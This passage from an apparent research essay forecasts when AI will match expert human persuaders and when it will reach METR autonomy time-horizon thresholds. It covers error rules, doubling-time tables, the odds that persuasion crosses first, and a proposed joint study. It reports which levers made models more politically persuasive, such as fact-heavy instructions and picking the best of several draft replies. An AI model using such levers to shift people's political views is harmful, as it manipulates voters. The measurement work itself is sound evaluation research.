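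Specifying a fixed set of defences works less well for harms that involve a whole society. A company can list its security rules, but nobody can list everything that protects voters from manipulation, including their friends, habits and distrust of strangers. Equal-harm thresholds are therefore most practical for narrow harms such as theft, fraud and sabotage, and least practical for the political harms that first made many people worry about AI persuasion.

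## How precisely can the two crossing dates be compared?

Suppose a river is rising by 2 cm an hour and its gauge may be wrong by 6 cm. The time at which the water will reach the top of the bank is then uncertain by three hours. If the river rises by only 1 cm an hour, the same gauge leaves six hours of uncertainty. Crossing dates follow the same rule:

error in the date ≈ error in the score or threshold / speed of the trend.

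If the errors in the score and the threshold are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, errors of 3 and 4 points give a combined error of 5 points. Dividing that by the speed gives the error in the crossing date.

### Doubling times for autonomy

Time horizons grow exponentially, so errors are easiest to count in doublings. An error of one doubling shifts the crossing date by one doubling time. If horizons double every four months, raising the threshold from 16 hours to 32 hours delays the crossing by four months, as does raising it from 16 minutes to 32 minutes.

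People quote doubling times of about three, four and seven months. All three appear in METR's January 2026 analysis, and they differ in which models they cover. The last column uses the earlier example of a system with a 12-hour horizon that needs to reach a working month (167 hours), which is 3.8 doublings away.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Delay if the threshold doubles | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
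|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 6.5 months | 25 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4.3 months | 16 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.9 months | 11 months |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The 196-day figure is based on both new estimates and old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest.

Growth seems to have sped up, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. On METR's previous tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on computing. Developers can raise that share quickly while it is small, but not indefinitely.

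The 131-day figure is the best of the three for dating a recent crossing because it leaves out the slow early years and METR gives a 95% confidence interval for it, from 107 to 161 days. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure. The 131-day figure is still provisional, because in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

The rule also converts the uncertainty in a single model's horizon into months. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, so the standard error is roughly 0.9 doublings, or a little under four months if the horizon doubles every four months.

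METR's choice of whose work to time can matter more than this. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a gap of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If that gap held generally, basing the horizon on maintainers' times while keeping the threshold at the same number of hours would delay the crossing by 9 to 17 months.

For a crossing that hasn't happened yet, uncertainty about the speed of the trend adds further error, which grows with the distance to the threshold. The three doubling times differ by less than four months, but the resulting estimates of the time needed to go from 12 hours to a working month differ by 14 months.

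### Gains in persuasion

Persuasion has no generally accepted doubling time. The main evidence on how it changes between models comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. These took place between December 2024 and May 2025, before the experiments with debaters and canvassers.

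The researchers studied what makes a model persuasive. They considered scale, measured by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training on text, and post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds to people. They also varied the instructions the models received and whether the models had personal information about the listener.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (95% interval where given) |
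|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, all models | 1.6 pp (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Ten times the computation, models with identical post-training | 1.8 pp (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Ten times the computation, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.3 pp (−1.2 to 1.9) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 pp |
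| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 pp (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Using personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp (0.2 to 0.6) |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. The gap between their persuasive effects is larger than the 3.2 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computation. Picking among draft replies raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 pp to 9 pp, enough to match the older GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 pp on average to models that already had their developers' post-training.

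None of these gains is a gain per year. If developers quadrupled the computation behind their largest models every year, the first row of the table would imply a gain of

1.59 × log₁₀(4) = 0.96 pp a year.

That leaves out post-training, which seems to matter more and has no regular schedule. It also relies on the trend across all models, but the models that developers post-trained themselves, which are the ones people use, showed no reliable gain from scale.

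Estimating the speed from release dates doesn't work either. The newer GPT-4o came out less than eight months after the older one, and the gain between them amounts to about 5.5 pp a year. Grok 3 came out about six months after the older GPT-4o and moved attitudes by 9.1 pp, compared with 8.6 pp for the older GPT-4o, a gain of only 0.8 pp a year. A score uncertainty of 1.5 pp would shift the crossing date by about three months at the first speed and 22 months at the second.

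### No clear trend over calendar time

The later experiments with human experts don't provide the missing trend. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't design them to measure progress over time, and they plotted a separate estimate for each of six models without reporting a trend by release date. They describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best. Clark lists Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest, followed by GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

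Clark's list groups the models by developer, so it may not be an exact ranking. But if the order is roughly right, the developer mattered more than the release date. Opus 4.1, from August 2025, was more persuasive than GPT-5.4, from the spring of 2026. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.1, as one would expect if Anthropic's models were improving, but two models are too few to estimate how fast.

The averages don't show a rise either. AI did slightly worse in the third experiment than in the first two, but the mix of models had changed, so the drop isn't evidence that AI became less persuasive.

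A change of instructions could explain much of the apparent progress between the two sets of experiments, which also covered different issues. The best unmodified model in the 2025 research, the newer GPT-4o, moved attitudes by 11.8 pp, and the average in the first two experiments with human experts was 13.9 pp. The 2025 figure is an average over eight sets of instructions, while the later experiments used only the most successful one, which tells the model to provide information. In the 2025 research, that instruction produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition, and the most persuasive models gained more from it than the older GPT-4o did.

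*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), a wider review, has the same problem. It combined earlier comparisons of AI and humans, adding studies to the average in order of year. AI was somewhat less persuasive than humans in studies from 2021 and 2022, and adding studies from 2024 and 2025 brought the average to about equal. The researchers caution that the change may reflect how people used the models, since newer studies more often let the AI hold a conversation or tailor its arguments.

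A running average is also a poor way to date a crossing because it still includes the old studies. Suppose AI was 6 points behind humans in each of three early studies and 2 points ahead in each of three later ones. With equal weights, the average would still put AI 2 points behind.

### When progress comes in jumps

If the persuasion score rose by 1 pp a year (an invented rate), an uncertainty of 1.5 pp in the score would make the crossing date uncertain by 18 months under the date-error rule. A 1.5 pp uncertainty is realistic, since AI's lead over the same uncoached debaters is 4.6 pp in one reasonable analysis and 6.0 pp in another.

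Some test design choices would move the date much further. Limiting the AI to human speed and message length lowered its result by 4.2 pp, equivalent to more than four years of progress at this rate.

But the rule assumes steady progress, and persuasion may advance in jumps. Among the four models in the last of the 2025 experiments, the best score was 8.6 pp until Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and it reached 11.8 pp with the newer GPT-4o in late March. If we take these scores at face value, models crossed thresholds of 9 pp and 11.5 pp within about six weeks of each other. At a steady 1 pp a year, the crossings would have been two and a half years apart.

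An error in the threshold makes little difference to the crossing date if the assumed and true values fall within the same jump. But if the true value is just above the top of that jump, the crossing won't happen until the next one, which may be years later. Dividing the threshold error by an average speed gives a reasonable estimate of the typical error in the date, but it can be far off for a particular threshold.

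### The chance that persuasion comes first

Suppose forecasters expect persuasion to cross its threshold six months before autonomy. They give the persuasion date a standard error of 18 months, as in the invented example, and the autonomy date one of 4 months, about what the interval for Opus 4.6 implies. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that persuasion comes first is

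P = Φ(L / √(σ_P² + σ_A²)).

L is the expected lead, σ_P and σ_A are the two standard errors, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. The combined error is √(18² + 4²) = 18.4 months. The lead is 6 / 18.4 = 0.33 standard deviations, so the chance is 63%.

The chance that persuasion crosses first is about 63%, not much better than a coin toss, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the persuasion date. Halving the error in that date would raise the chance to 73%, while halving the error in the autonomy date would leave it at 63%. Further research to determine the order should therefore focus on persuasion. With the original errors, persuasion would need an expected lead of 30 months to have a 95% chance of crossing first.

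Errors in the two dates can also share a cause. A shortage of computer chips or a slowdown in the gains from post-training might delay both crossings. Such errors partly cancel out when we compare the dates, because they are in the same direction. Other causes move the dates in opposite directions. If developers spent more of their post-training effort on programming and less on conversation, the autonomy crossing would come earlier than expected and the persuasion crossing later.

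The correlation ρ measures how strongly the errors move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in the same direction). It changes the combined error to

√(σ_P² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Pσ_A).

The table gives the chance that persuasion comes first when its expected lead is six months.

| Standard errors (persuasion, autonomy) | ρ = −0.8 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 4 months | 61% | 63% | 66% |
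| 18 and 18 months | 57% | 59% | 70% |

Shared causes of error make little difference in the first row, because a 4-month error can't cancel much of an 18-month error. They matter more when both dates are about equally uncertain.

The normal distribution is doubtful for persuasion because errors in the assumed speed of progress do not shift the crossing date symmetrically. Suppose the best system is 3 pp below the threshold. Reaching it would take three years at 1 pp a year, one and a half years at 2 pp a year, and six years at 0.5 pp a year, and would never happen if progress stopped. Halving the speed from 1 pp a year therefore delays the date by three years, while doubling it brings the date forward by only one and a half.

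Forecasters can include these possibilities in a simulation. They would draw thousands of plausible combinations of scores, thresholds and speeds for both abilities, calculate the two dates in each, and count how often persuasion crosses first. A case in which only autonomy crosses would count as autonomy crossing first. The result would still depend on which speeds the forecasters considered plausible, and the experiments so far don't narrow that range much for persuasion.

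### A study that could compare the dates

Better data would require one team, or two teams with a shared plan, to test both abilities in the same models. At least four of the six models in the experiments with human experts (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) also have METR time horizons. But the two sets of tests may have used different versions of a model with the same name, and two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 pp. Testers would have to record the exact version and test both abilities before the developer changed or withdrew it.

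They would also need to put equal effort into getting the best performance out of each model. METR tries out scaffolds on a small practice set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to ability before running the model on a separate, larger set. The testing software can still affect the estimate. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes with METR's old software and 6.0 minutes with the new software, a difference of 0.6 doublings.

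Persuasion researchers could do the same by trying several instructions, and several ways of choosing among draft replies, on practice issues with practice participants. This could have a large effect on how persuasive the models appear. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved attitudes by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average combination. If one team tuned its models this thoroughly and the other did not tune its own, the order of the crossings might reflect the tuning.

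Equal budgets are a fair starting point, but the same amount of work may bring out nearly all of a model's persuasive ability and only half of its software ability. The teams could report scores at several levels of effort. If a model missed the threshold but its score was still rising at the highest level, it might still be able to reach the threshold with more work.

Researchers should also choose both human comparison groups by the same rule. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience, while the elite debaters had competed for an average of 8.9 years and had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. A joint study could recruit persuaders and programmers at random from people with five to ten years of paid experience, offer both groups the same rewards for good results, and count their failures.

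The teams would publish their thresholds before testing anything. They might choose the average effect of the professional persuaders in a 15-minute conversation, and the professional programmers' success rate on eight-hour tasks. They would also have to decide in advance how to treat unclear results. They could count a model as above a threshold only if its whole 95% interval lies above it, and as below only if the whole interval lies below it.

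Each round of testing would need new listeners and should include human persuaders and at least one older AI model. If the older model's effect falls from one round to the next while the humans' effect stays the same, people have probably become more resistant to AI persuasion.

Dating the persuasion crossing precisely takes many conversations. At the hypothetical rate of 1 pp a year, a standard error of four months in the date corresponds to a third of a percentage point in persuasive effect. If attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing one model with one group of humans at that precision takes 7,200 conversations on each side. The total of 14,400 for one model is about three quarters of the number in all four experiments with human experts combined.

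### Crossing dates as intervals

The best available system changes only when a new one is released, so the study should report each crossing as an interval, from the last release at which every system was clearly below the threshold to the first at which one was clearly above it. METR already publishes the confidence intervals needed to do this for autonomy.

| Threshold for the time horizon | Last model clearly below | First model clearly above | Crossing |
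|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (32 to 106 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) | February to November 2025 |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4 (58 to 170 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) | May 2025 to February 2026 |

Doubling the threshold from two hours to four moved both ends of the interval by three months, close to what a doubling time of 89 days would predict. Using only METR's best estimates gives a shift of seven months, because OpenAI's o3 passed two hours by one minute in April 2025 and no model in the January analysis passed four hours until Opus 4.5 in November. A date based on best estimates can therefore depend on a difference of one minute, although it looks more exact than an interval.

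If the persuasion interval ends before the autonomy interval begins, persuasion crossed the threshold first. If the intervals overlap, the order is uncertain, even if their midpoints are far apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite a debating system from 2021 that could not match professional debaters, and the models that beat elite debaters were tested from October 2025 onwards. Even if we generously treat the two tests as equivalent, AI could have reached expert debaters' level of persuasion at any time in a period of more than four years. Nearly all of the interval for a two-hour time horizon falls within that period, so these data can't show which crossing came first.

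Researchers could narrow the persuasion interval by testing models from the years in between against experts, but they can no longer do this for every model. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January 2026, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, can still be tested. But a new test would measure how well they persuade today's listeners, who may be more used to chatbots than the public was in 2024.
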